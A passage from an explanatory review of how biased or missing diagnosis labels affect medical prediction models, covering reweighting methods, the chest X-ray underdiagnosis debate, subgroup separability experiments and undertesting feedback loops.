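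The reason also applies to equal opportunity, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups. The simulated classifier was wrong 40% of the time in both groups. At that error rate, it catches 60% of the true cases in the group where it flags half of people and 86% in the group where it flags 80%. The best classifier therefore has unequal true-positive rates even on perfect data, so requiring equal rates excludes it.

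The correction also needed a lot of data. The corrected model agreed with the best classifier 98% of the time with 30,000 training cases, but only 84% with 300. With 3,000 cases, an uncorrected model did better whenever 20% or less of the smaller group's positive cases were missing. The model had only seven parameters, far fewer than an image network. However, an error rate of 40% makes labels very noisy, and a cleaner problem would probably need fewer cases.

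### A stronger claim for reweighting

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, go further than Blum and Stangl and argue that suitable weights can make training on biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones. They imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased against some group. The true labels satisfy a fairness requirement, such as equal rates in all groups, and the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the given amount of bias allows. (Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

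If the requirement is equal rates, it follows that within each group

true odds = *k* × recorded odds

where odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it, and *k* is the same for every member of the group. Weights that depend only on group and label can then undo the bias. The algorithm finds them by trial. It trains a model, checks whether its predictions meet the requirement, adjusts the weights and trains again.

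Multiplying the recorded odds by a constant *k* would correct for missed diagnoses if they lowered every patient's odds by the same factor, but they don't. If a group of patients has no recorded cases, its recorded odds are zero, and multiplying by *k* leaves them at zero. Even when diagnoses are missed purely at random, the factor depends on the patient's risk. In the example with typical symptoms, the recorded odds would need multiplying by 11 to get from 45% to 90%, but only by 2.1 to get from 5% to 10%. No single *k* can do both, which is why the weight of 2.25 came close for the low-risk patients and fell far short for the others.

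Jiang and Nachum also tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on these labels recognized 88.2% of the test digits, compared with 96.2% after reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the errors were random, and the researchers specified that 10% of the digits should be twos. The equivalent number for a disease is its true base rate, which the records don't contain.

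### Leaving out the untested patients

Many false negatives come from counting untested patients as healthy, so a developer might train only on patients who had the test. Their labels are as accurate as the test itself. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, such a model can in principle estimate the true risk, but the tested patients are not a representative sample.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, studied models that were made fair on such a selected sample. They call the unfairness that remains in the full population residual unfairness. It arises when the selection was stricter for one group than for another, and they prove that under certain conditions it harms the same group that the selection harmed.

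Kallus and Zhou give an example from policing. New York's police recorded whether they found a weapon on each person they stopped, but there is no such record for people they didn't stop. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on these stops and set a separate threshold for each racial group so that the model would target 11% of the innocent people stopped in every group. They then estimated that, in the city's whole population, it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people. They adjusted these estimates for race and police precinct, and assumed that the people stopped were otherwise typical of their group and precinct.

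A model could have equal true-positive rates for men and women among tested patients but unequal rates among everyone who comes to the emergency department. If doctors test women for heart attacks only when their symptoms are unmistakable, the tested women who have heart attacks will be easy cases, and the model will seem to work better for women than it does.

A different kind of reweighting can help by giving each tested patient a weight that reflects how common similar patients are in the full population compared with the tested sample. If only one in ten women with jaw pain had a troponin test, each tested woman counts for ten. This works because the tested women's labels are correct, so the weights multiply real positives.

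Reweighting requires the developer to have the features of the full population, including untested patients. The decision to test must not depend on the disease in any way that the recorded features don't capture. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks grey and frightened breaks this condition unless someone records those signs. At least some patients of every kind must also have been tested. If no woman with jaw pain had the test, the developer has no such patient to give extra weight to.

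### Do real diseases meet the conditions?

Many diseases don't have equal base rates. In the Amsterdam study, for example, heart attacks were much more common in men than in women, even counting the unrecognized ones. Weights that made these rates equal would either raise the women's rate or lower the men's. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates with an example from outside medicine, alleged crimes that different groups commit about equally often but for which the police arrest one group far more. Some diseases may follow the same pattern, but a developer would need a careful survey to confirm this before choosing the weights.

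The assumption that diagnoses are missed at random is even harder to defend. Bekker and Davis note that diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose, and that whether an ill person sees a doctor depends on income and on how bad the symptoms are. If doctors miss less obvious cases more often and the detection rate depends only on the true risk, the recorded rates exaggerate the difference between clear and unclear cases but still rank patients correctly. But detection often depends on the kind of symptom too. In the earlier table, patients with chest pain and patients with jaw pain had the same risk, but doctors found every case with chest pain and none with jaw pain.

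The conditions are most plausible when an error has little to do with the patient's illness. If a hospital lost a random part of one clinic's diagnosis codes when it changed its software, the remaining codes would be a fair sample of the clinic's cases. If the clinic's patients were also as likely to be ill as everyone else, reweighting would be a reasonable repair. But most of the disparities that clinicians worry about come from errors that are related to the illness, such as diagnoses missed because the symptoms were atypical or because nobody ordered a test.

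A developer can't tell from the labels and features alone whether a group has less disease or more missed diagnoses, because both can produce the same data. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call unequal underdiagnosis "unsolvable with only core predictors and outcomes". Their correction for chronic kidney disease also uses records of who was tested and how advanced the disease was when doctors found it.

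## Why do model selection and fairness audits miss the problem?

Developers usually test a model on patients whose data they held back from training. Those patients' diagnoses come from the same records, so doctors missed the same kinds of cases. As a result, a model that has learned the doctors' errors can score higher than one that has avoided them.

### Scoring two models on the same records

In world 1 of the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 patients in group B were ill and doctors recorded 100 of them. Suppose now, for simplicity, that the features identify every ill patient. The 100 recorded patients had chest pain, and the 100 missed ones had jaw pain and nausea. A perfect model flags all 200, while a model that matches the records flags only the 100 with chest pain.

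| Group B | Perfect model, scored on records | Perfect model, in truth | Record-matching model, scored on records | Record-matching model, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Judged against the records, the perfect model seems to raise 100 false alarms among the 900 patients without a diagnosis, or 11%. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who have a positive label, is only 50%. The record-matching model appears to make no errors, even though it misses half of the ill patients.

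Cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data in turn after training it on the rest, doesn't reveal systematic errors in the diagnoses. It exposes a model that has memorized accidents in its training data, because those don't recur in new patients, but systematic errors recur in the test data too. With five parts of 200 patients, each part contains about 20 ill patients with a diagnosis and 20 without. The perfect model flags both groups, so it gets about 20 apparent false alarms each time, and the model that matches the records scores better in all five rounds. More data of the same kind would only make cross-validation more certain to favor the wrong model.

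A fairness audit fails in the same way. In group A, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and doctors recorded them all, so both models make no errors there. Against these records, an auditor will see that the perfect model has a false-positive rate of 0% in group A and 11% in group B, and may conclude that it overdiagnoses group B. The record-matching model has the same rate in both groups, even though it finds every ill patient in group A and only half of those in group B. An equal-opportunity check doesn't help either, because both models flag every recorded case.

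A common check compares the share of patients flagged in each group, which requires no labels. It would raise a warning here because the record-matching model flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B. But those rates are correct in world 2, where the disease really is half as common in group B.

The example depends on the missed patients having something in common. If doctors had missed half the cases at random, no model could separate the missed cases from the recorded ones. Every model's AUC in group B would then move toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the best model would still score highest. Its AUC would be 1 in group A and about 0.94 in group B, and the labels alone would account for the gap. Petersen and colleagues warn that random label errors can make a model look worse than it is, which makes comparisons between groups unreliable. When the training and test data share systematic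 errors, they consider the resulting harm undetectable.

### The chest X-ray dispute

Researchers have argued over this problem in chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public data sets and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). MIMIC-CXR comes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted the labels in all three from radiologists' written reports.

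The study focused on the label "no finding", which applies to images with none of the listed diseases marked as present. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of images with a recorded disease that the model classifies as "no finding". The researchers used one threshold for all patients, chosen to maximize the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and true-positive rate.

In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in the Stanford data. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but that data set had few test images of people over 80, and the hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

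In groups with more underdiagnosis, the model less often classified healthy patients as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. They acknowledged that their labels "may already contain the same bias".

If radiologists missed disease in some patients, the measured underdiagnosis rate is unreliable, because those patients are labeled "no finding" and left out of it. If the model misses the disease too, the evaluation counts its answer as correct.

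Bernhardt and colleagues objected that the researchers had split each data set at random into training and test images, so both parts contained the same label errors. With such test labels, a model that has learned to miss disease in one group may show no disparity, while a fair model may show one because it recognizes disease in mislabelled images. The disparities can be interpreted as underdiagnosis by the model only if the test labels are mostly correct in every group. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be mostly correct too, and the model could not have learned its bias from them.

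This argument is strong against the explanation that the models learned bias from the labels, but it leaves other causes open. The direction of the gaps also makes it unlikely that missed diagnoses alone made fair models look unfair in the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues. A perfect model tested on labels with missed diagnoses would seem to overdiagnose the affected group, as in the two-model example, but they found the opposite.

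Unequal misdiagnosis could still have affected what the models learned. If radiologists recorded disease less often in one group, even when the images showed the same thing, a model that can recognize the group will give patients in that group higher scores for "no finding". It will do the same if disease really is rarer in the group.

Bernhardt and colleagues showed that recorded disease differed between groups. In the Stanford data, 7% of white, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40 had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the shares were 15%, 14% and 21%. With a single threshold, higher "no finding" scores for young patients lead the model to classify more of the ill ones as healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the study could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, but they did not claim that the models were fair.

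Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if disease is less common in one group, because the patients whom the model misses are at a disadvantage either way. That is a good reason to care about a gap in underdiagnosis rates, but the remedy still depends on what causes it. Adjusting the threshold can compensate for a difference in how common the disease is, but it cannot identify the patients whom the radiologists missed.

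A second comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), raised the problem of confounding. A confounding factor differs between groups and also affects the result, so a difference it causes can seem to come from group membership. Age is an obvious candidate here.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to both comments. In *Diagnosis*, an article for the magazine The Pathologist, Lee (2022) reports that they agreed with several points, particularly about differences in prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data, and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that the data sets contain biases and that developers must address them before using such models on patients. Most of the criticism is compatible with that conclusion, since Bernhardt and colleagues also thought the data might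 be biased in several ways.

### Checking the labels against the reports

Two of the original researchers later helped check the labels directly. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2022), a radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group. Only 64.1% of the labels were correct.

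Label accuracy differed significantly by age, but not by sex or ethnicity. Labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 or over and most accurate for those between 18 and 40. The researchers' models also performed much worse in older patients, and poor labels may explain part of that gap. However, older patients often have several diseases, which makes their reports harder for software and radiologists to classify.

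The check suggests that the software is not the main source of the gaps by race and sex, though a sample of this size could miss a modest difference. The check could not detect diseases that the original radiologists had overlooked, because the reader saw only their reports and not the images. The sample also contained only "no finding" labels, so it can't show how often the software recorded a disease that the report did not mention.

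### Thresholds, views and age

The critics, Glocker, Jones and colleagues, followed up with an experiment in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They trained similar models on the Boston and Stanford data and set each threshold so that 20% of all images with a recorded disease would be classified as "no finding". They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had the same size, similar ages and the same share of each label. The table gives the underdiagnosis rate, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined it, before and after resampling.

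| Group | Boston, original | Boston, resampled | Stanford, original | Stanford, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Asian | 17% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Black | 25% | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Women | 21% | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Men | 19% | 19% | 20% | 20% |

Resampling removed the higher rate for Black patients at Stanford and most of the excess in Boston, but it did not remove every disparity. Before resampling, the Stanford model detected 71% of recorded cases of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in Black patients and 77% in white patients. After resampling, it detected 72% and 78%.

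Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The models trained at Stanford and in Boston had the same "no finding" rates on the Boston images, 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients. They concluded that the make-up of the test data, rather than bias in the model, might explain the gaps.

Neither experiment rules out label bias. Both data sets used the same labelling software, and radiologists at the two hospitals could make similar errors, so a model trained at either hospital might learn the same bias. Resampling equalizes the recorded share of disease across groups, but those records may be wrong. In the Boston data, 38% of Black patients' images were labelled "no finding", compared with about 30% for the other groups. If part of that difference came from missed diagnoses, resampling would hide it.

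Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether such gaps arise at the shared threshold in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 117 chest X-ray models by pairing each of nine image encoders (networks that convert an image into a list of numbers) with each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of recorded cases in validation data. These models detect the presence of a finding, so a false positive is a false alarm rather than a missed disease.

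None of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC within either hospital. AUC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. But false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the models raised false alarms on a median of 13% of Hispanic patients' images that lacked the finding, compared with 28% for white patients. They detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' images that showed it, compared with 70% for white patients.

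The direction of the X-ray, called the view, could explain part of such gaps. Technicians usually take a chest X-ray from back to front, but from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each view. In their own data, 114 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in false-positive rates when they compared patients within the same hospital. When they compared only patients who also had the same view and age band, 88 still did. View and age therefore don't seem to explain most of the racial gaps, and some of the drop may only reflect the smaller groups being compared.

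Age mattered much more for insurance gaps. Within hospitals, 116 models had a significant gap in false-positive rates between insurance groups, but only 18 did when patients were compared within age bands. This supports Mukherjee and colleagues' concern and casts doubt on insurance differences that are not adjusted for age.

The way auditors test for gaps can also produce false ones. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, although none did within either hospital. The hospitals had different proportions of each racial group, so a difference between hospitals could look like one between races. The researchers also shuffled race at random among patients, which should remove any real gap. A test that treated every image as independent still found a "significant" gap in false-positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for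 a test that kept each patient's images together.

A non-significant difference in AUC does not prove that the models ranked every group equally well. In Boston, the median AUC gap was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) used the Boston data to test a newer type of model, which links images with text. Groups with a higher underdiagnosis rate again had a lower overdiagnosis rate. The underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

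Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Retraining can reduce performance. When Zhang and colleagues used training penalties to force equal error rates between groups, the models that achieved this performed worse for every group. But Lotfinia and colleagues did not test separate thresholds, and their error rates all depend on the data sets' own labels.

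Missed diagnoses could produce the same pattern of similar AUCs and different error rates. If doctors miss half of one group's cases at random, a model that can identify the group will learn half the true risk for its patients. It will still rank them correctly, but a shared threshold will give fewer false alarms and more missed cases in that group. A separate threshold for the group that equalizes true-positive rates would be a good repair, for the same reason that equal opportunity works during training. If doctors instead miss everyone with a particular symptom, the model may score those patients like healthy ones, in which case no threshold could separate the two.

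### Looking for label bias without clean labels

Worlds 1 and 2 have identical records, so no statistic calculated from the records alone can prove label bias. Such a statistic may still give developers a reason to investigate.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes one called the separation difference. The developer trains a model on the recorded labels and measures how well it ranks patients, both across groups and within them. The cross-group part is

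P(a recorded case in A scores above an unrecorded patient in B) − P(a recorded case in B scores above an unrecorded patient in A)

The within-group part is group A's AUC minus group B's, and the separation difference is the average of the two parts. A high value means the model distinguishes group B's recorded cases from patients without a diagnosis less well than it does group A's.

The researchers tested the separation difference by changing positive labels to negative ones in the disadvantaged group. On nearly all of their seven data sets, including the NIH chest X-rays, it rose as they changed more labels. It stayed fairly stable when they removed people from the group or added a feature that revealed group membership. On Compas, a data set about criminal defendants, it barely rose even with heavy label bias.

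These tests compare a data set with versions of itself that contain more errors. A developer has only one version and doesn't know what the value would be with correct labels. The researchers also give no cut-off for a worrying value.

The measure can also miss severe bias. In the two-model example, the record-matching model scores every recorded case above every unrecorded patient, both within and across groups. All the probabilities in the calculation are therefore 1, and the separation difference is zero, even though doctors missed half of the cases in group B.

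Developers can learn more from an outcome that doesn't depend on the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues compared their models' "no finding" predictions with whether patients survived their hospital stay, left within ten days, and left within seven days of the X-ray. Calibration against the recorded labels did not differ significantly between groups. But among patients with the same predicted probability of "no finding", those whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" died more often and stayed in hospital longer. Length of stay also varied with age.

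This check reveals label bias only if equally ill patients have the same outcomes in every group. That is doubtful across age groups, since an 85-year-old may need a longer stay than a 30-year-old with the same lung disease. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether such differences in care explained their result. Similar outcomes would not prove that the labels are correct either, because a missed disease may not kill the patient or lengthen the stay.

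Disease severity at diagnosis can also provide a clue, as in the Californian study of dementia. If doctors need stronger evidence before they diagnose one group, its recorded cases will be more advanced on average. For other diseases, a developer could compare tumour stage or kidney function at diagnosis between groups.

Even if the disease progresses equally fast in every group, a difference in severity doesn't show how many cases doctors never found, because patients in one group may have come to the doctor later.

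Equal severity between recorded and missed cases isn't reassuring either. It occurs when doctors miss cases at random, but it could also occur if they overlook heart attacks in patients like Ruth because the pain is in the jaw, provided those heart attacks are no milder than the ones with chest pain.

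## How much damage do biased labels do in experiments?

Researchers can't measure the harm from wrong labels in ordinary medical records, because the correct labels are missing. So they start with labels they assume are correct and make some of the training labels wrong in one group. They then train a model on the altered data and test it on people whose labels they didn't change.

### Wrong labels compared with missing patients

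*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares label bias with a shortage of data. In seven data sets, the researchers either removed members of a disadvantaged group from training or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They ran every experiment ten times.

The table shows how far the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate fell below the other group's in unaltered test data. The last column gives subgroup separability, which is how well a second model can predict a person's group from the same inputs, measured as an AUC.

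| Data and disadvantaged group | Labels unchanged | Group left out | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin photographs, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
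| No reoffending (Compas), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Training the X-ray model without any women raised the gap in true-positive rate between men and women from 1 to 6 percentage points. Keeping all the women but changing a fifth of their positive labels to negative raised it to 9 points, and changing all of them raised it to 48. The men's rate hardly changed.

Including mislabelled patients in the training data can do more harm than leaving them out, because the model learns something false from them. A model trained only on men's X-rays works fairly well on women if the disease looks similar in both. If the data also include women whose diagnoses were missed, the model learns that the same shadow is less likely to mean disease in a woman.

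The evidence for leaving a group out is weaker than the evidence that label bias is harmful. With a fifth of the positive labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in most of the data sets, but the difference was usually smaller than the variation between runs. The paper contradicts itself on chest X-rays. The gaps of 0.06 and 0.09 imply that leaving women out was better, but the direct comparison of the two options has the opposite sign. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups first for testing models.

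In the employment and Compas data, the gap did not change significantly even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was wrong. These data sets also have the lowest separability. The wrong labels still did harm, because the true-positive rate fell in both groups.

### Why it matters whether the model can recognize the group

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied this effect in five collections of medical images. They split each collection by sex, age, race or skin type where the data allowed, giving eleven comparisons. In each, they mislabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They then compared ten models trained on these labels with ten trained on the original ones.

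Separability varied widely. The AUC for predicting a patient's sex was 0.64 from photographs of the retina, 0.72 from images of skin lesions and at least 0.98 from chest X-rays. Where separability was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

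The explanation follows from how a model combines what it learned about each group:

predicted risk = sum over groups of (recorded risk in the group × probability that the patient belongs to it)

Suppose 64% of the patients whose scans show a certain pattern are ill, in both groups. Doctors missed a quarter of the cases in group B, so the recorded risk there is 48%. A model that can recognize group B will predict 48% for its members and won't flag them if the threshold is 50%. A model that can't tell the groups apart will predict the average recorded risk for everyone. If group B makes up 30% of these patients, that average is 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 48% = 59%, and the model flags patients from both groups. If group B makes up 90%, the average is just under 50%, and the model flags patients from neither group. A fairness audit would then find no gap between the groups, even with perfect test labels.

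Biased labels also seem to make a model more likely to recognize the group. Jones and colleagues froze their trained networks and retrained only the last layer to predict group membership. Networks trained on biased labels retained more information about the group when the images contained more of it, while networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two.

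However, all six comparisons with separability above 0.9 used chest X-rays, and the five below 0.9 used skin or retina images. The X-ray collections were also much larger, with 127,118 and 183,207 images, compared with 420 in the retina collection. Some of the difference could therefore come from the type of image, or because a loss of accuracy is harder to detect in a small data set.

### The same images with different groups

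A study of mammograms avoids this problem by grouping the same images in different ways. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained models to recognize dense breast tissue. Radiologists grade density from A to D, and the researchers counted C and D as dense. They grouped about 192,000 images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three equal groups that no model could tell apart.

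They relabelled 30% of the grade C patients as not dense, in one group at a time. They then set a single threshold for all patients so that 10% of the validation images labelled "not dense" would be false positives (validation data is held back for tuning the model). They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels biased in the same way as the training data. The table shows the true-positive rate for the mislabelled group, measured against the correct labels.

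| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No label bias | Biased training labels, correct validation labels | Biased training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random group | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

When the mislabelled group was small and recognizable, it lost 13 to 17 percentage points even with correct validation labels. The model had learned to give that group's dense images lower scores, but the threshold depended mostly on Hologic images. With a random group, correct validation labels prevented almost all the damage. With biased validation labels, the true-positive rate fell to about 0.83 in all three random groups, including the two with correct training labels.

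The drop to 0.518 for Hologic comes mainly from the threshold. Relabelling 30% of the grade C patients moves roughly 23,000 dense images into the "not dense" class, where they make up about a fifth of the total. A model that correctly flagged 90% of them would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 17% even if it made no real false alarms. To bring the apparent rate down to 10%, the developer has to raise the threshold until the model misses many dense images. The real false-positive rate for Hologic images fell to about 1%, compared with the intended 10%.

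Correct validation labels led to a lower threshold, which nearly restored the true-positive rate for Hologic images because the model still ranked most of them in the right order. But the lower threshold raised the false-positive rate for GE images from 17% to 23%, although their labels were correct.

### When hiding the group helps

If the damage depends on the model recognizing the group, an obvious remedy is to prevent it from doing so, as the learned representations described earlier are meant to do. Jones and Glocker report experiments comparing such methods with ordinary training, using the same eleven comparisons and an unbiased test set. They averaged the results over three kinds of bias: wrong labels, different base rates and different presentation of the disease.

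Hiding group membership improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and maintained it for the other when separability was high, but made accuracy substantially worse for both when separability was low. The results also varied widely between the three kinds of bias, so the average is a poor guide to how well the method works against wrong labels specifically.

Hiding patients' group from the model can help when the disease looks the same in both groups and one group has reliable labels. The model then has to use one rule for everybody, and the reliable labels bring its predictions for the other group closer to the truth. In the example with a true risk of 64%, hiding the group would raise the estimate for group B from 48% to the blended figure of 59%.

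Hiding a patient's group from the model fails when the same image or symptoms mean different things in different groups. If jaw pain and nausea are a common sign of heart attack in women but usually harmless in men, a model needs the patient's sex to estimate risk from them. Hiding it would lower the predicted risk for women like Ruth even if every label were correct. And if very few men have these symptoms, the men's records contain hardly any correct examples for the model to learn from.

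Jones and Glocker also prove that if the test data have the same biases as the training data, these methods can't both remove group information that ordinary training would have used and keep all the information that helps predict the labels. A developer who scores models on ordinary held-out records may therefore reject a method even where it would help patients.

### Undertesting in theory and simulation

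The experiments described so far removed positive labels directly. In their 2022 work on undertesting, Chang and colleagues instead modelled how wrong labels arise from doctors' decisions about whom to test. They assume that the test is always right and that developers label every untested patient as healthy.

They distinguish undertesting from disparate censorship, which means only that the overall testing rate differs between groups:

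P(test | group A) ≠ P(test | group B)

Undertesting of group B means that at some level of risk *r*,

P(test | *r*, group B) < P(test | *r*, group A)

Comparing overall testing rates can suggest undertesting where there is none, or miss it where it exists. If doctors order more heart tests for older people only because they are at higher risk, there is disparate censorship without undertesting. If two groups are tested at the same rate but one is sicker, the sicker group can be undertested without disparate censorship.

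Whether undertesting makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately depends on how the groups differ.

| Difference between the groups | When there is no gap in ranking |
|---|---|
| None | Always, even with severe undertesting |
| One group has more high-risk patients, but the same features mean the same risk | Doctors miss no cases, or they hold the higher-risk group to a testing standard no stricter than the other group's |
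| The same features mean different risks | Within each group, doctors weigh the features in the same way as the disease does, even if they test too few patients |

In the second row, undertesting the lower-risk group does not harm ranking, which may seem odd. Suppose everyone with a risk score above 5 is ill, and doctors test everyone in the lower-risk group who scores above 5 but test the higher-risk group only above 7. Between 5 and 7, nearly all the recorded cases come from the lower-risk group. That group's share of patients shrinks as the score rises, perhaps from 60% at a score of 5.2 to 30% at 6. The recorded rate of illness falls with it, although all of these patients are ill, so the model learns to rank sicker patients below less sick ones. If doctors undertest the lower-risk group instead, the recorded rate rises with the score, as it should.

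The third row covers cases like Ruth's. If doctors judged women's symptoms correctly but wanted stronger evidence before testing a woman, they would miss the women at lowest risk first, and a model that knew the patient's sex could still rank women correctly. But if doctors look mainly for chest pain, they miss high-risk women who have other symptoms, and the model ranks women incorrectly.

Chang and colleagues checked these results with simulated patients who had ten features each. They tested everyone in one group and raised the testing threshold in the other from 5 to 7 in steps of 0.4. The gap in AUC widened steadily when the higher-risk group was undertested, but stayed at 0.01 or less when the lower-risk group was, even when doctors missed nearly every case in that group. When they changed which features indicated disease in one group, the gap grew with the size of that change and with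 the share of untested patients.

The proofs for groups that differ assume that the features determine exactly who is ill, and that doctors test everyone above a fixed threshold and have a small chance of testing anyone below it. The researchers acknowledge that real decisions are less regular. A gap of zero also concerns only how patients are ranked, so the predicted risks may still be far too low.

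### How a model can reduce future testing

Chang and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which low predicted risks lead to even fewer tests. This loop could develop quickly. Suppose men and women with certain symptoms both have a 16% risk of heart attack, and doctors have been testing all the men but only a random half of the women. The model learns a risk of 16% for men and 8% for women. If the hospital now tests only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it will test all these men and none of these women. The next data set will contain no recorded heart attacks among these women, and a model fitted to it will give them a risk of zero.

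The loop requires doctors to follow the model closely. If they sometimes order a test despite a low score, or if untested patients return with a heart attack that somebody records, the data will still contain some of the missed cases. The researchers argue that the loop can occur but did not simulate it, so their work doesn't show how often it occurs or how fast it would develop in a hospital.

### Labels that people got wrong

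Experiments can avoid artificial errors by using a data set that contains both people's judgements and the facts they were judging, but such data sets are rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one on the school results of 856 students. People had looked at some facts about each student and guessed whether the student would succeed. The researchers trained models on these guesses and tested them against both the guesses and the actual results. They compared outcomes by the students' sex and their parents' education.

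Making a model fairer lowered its accuracy as measured against the biased labels but raised its accuracy as measured against the actual results. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the actual results, so a developer who had only the biased labels would probably have chosen the wrong method.

The benchmark covers ten methods, four of which are preprocessing methods: repairing features, flipping labels, resampling and learning new representations. Defrance and colleagues draw a separate conclusion about preprocessing from US census data on public health insurance, where they assume the labels are correct, but not from the school data. In the census data, preprocessing seldom made the differences between groups very small. Learned representations did so for some group definitions, but the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.63.

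The school results support the idea that fairness methods can partly offset biased judgements, but they are little help in estimating how large the benefit would be in medicine, because the data set is small and guessing from a list of facts is unlike examining a patient.

### Biased outlines in images

Labels can also be outlines that people have drawn around an object such as a tumour. Image segmentation models learn from these labels to outline such objects. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the outlines are worse for one group in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*. They measured accuracy by overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

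In one experiment, researchers shrank the outlines of women's faces in a set of 30,000 photographs. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the model's overlap with the correct outlines was 5.5 percentage points lower for women than for men. With three quarters shrunk, the gap was 17.0 points. Measured against the biased outlines, the gap appeared to narrow from 11.4 to 10.0 points. An auditor without the correct outlines would have concluded that the model had become fairer, when the real gap had tripled.

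The researchers then tried standard remedies, including penalties for unequal results, methods that hide the patient's group, and training methods designed for random label errors. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, these remedies left a gap of 5.5 to 6.7 points, no better than ordinary training. They worked better on photographs of skin lesions, where real annotators had drawn looser outlines for half of the darker-skinned patients. The gap fell from 19.6 points to between 13.0 and 14.7, although average overlap also fell by one or two points.

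Parikh and colleagues' own method gives the model each image's group during training instead of hiding it, so the model can learn how annotators outline each group. When the model makes predictions, it treats every image as if it came from the group with the better outlines. This reduced the gap to 0.5 points for faces and about 7 points for skin lesions. But someone has to know which group has the better outlines, and if both are biased, the method will reproduce the bias.

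### What artificial label flips leave out

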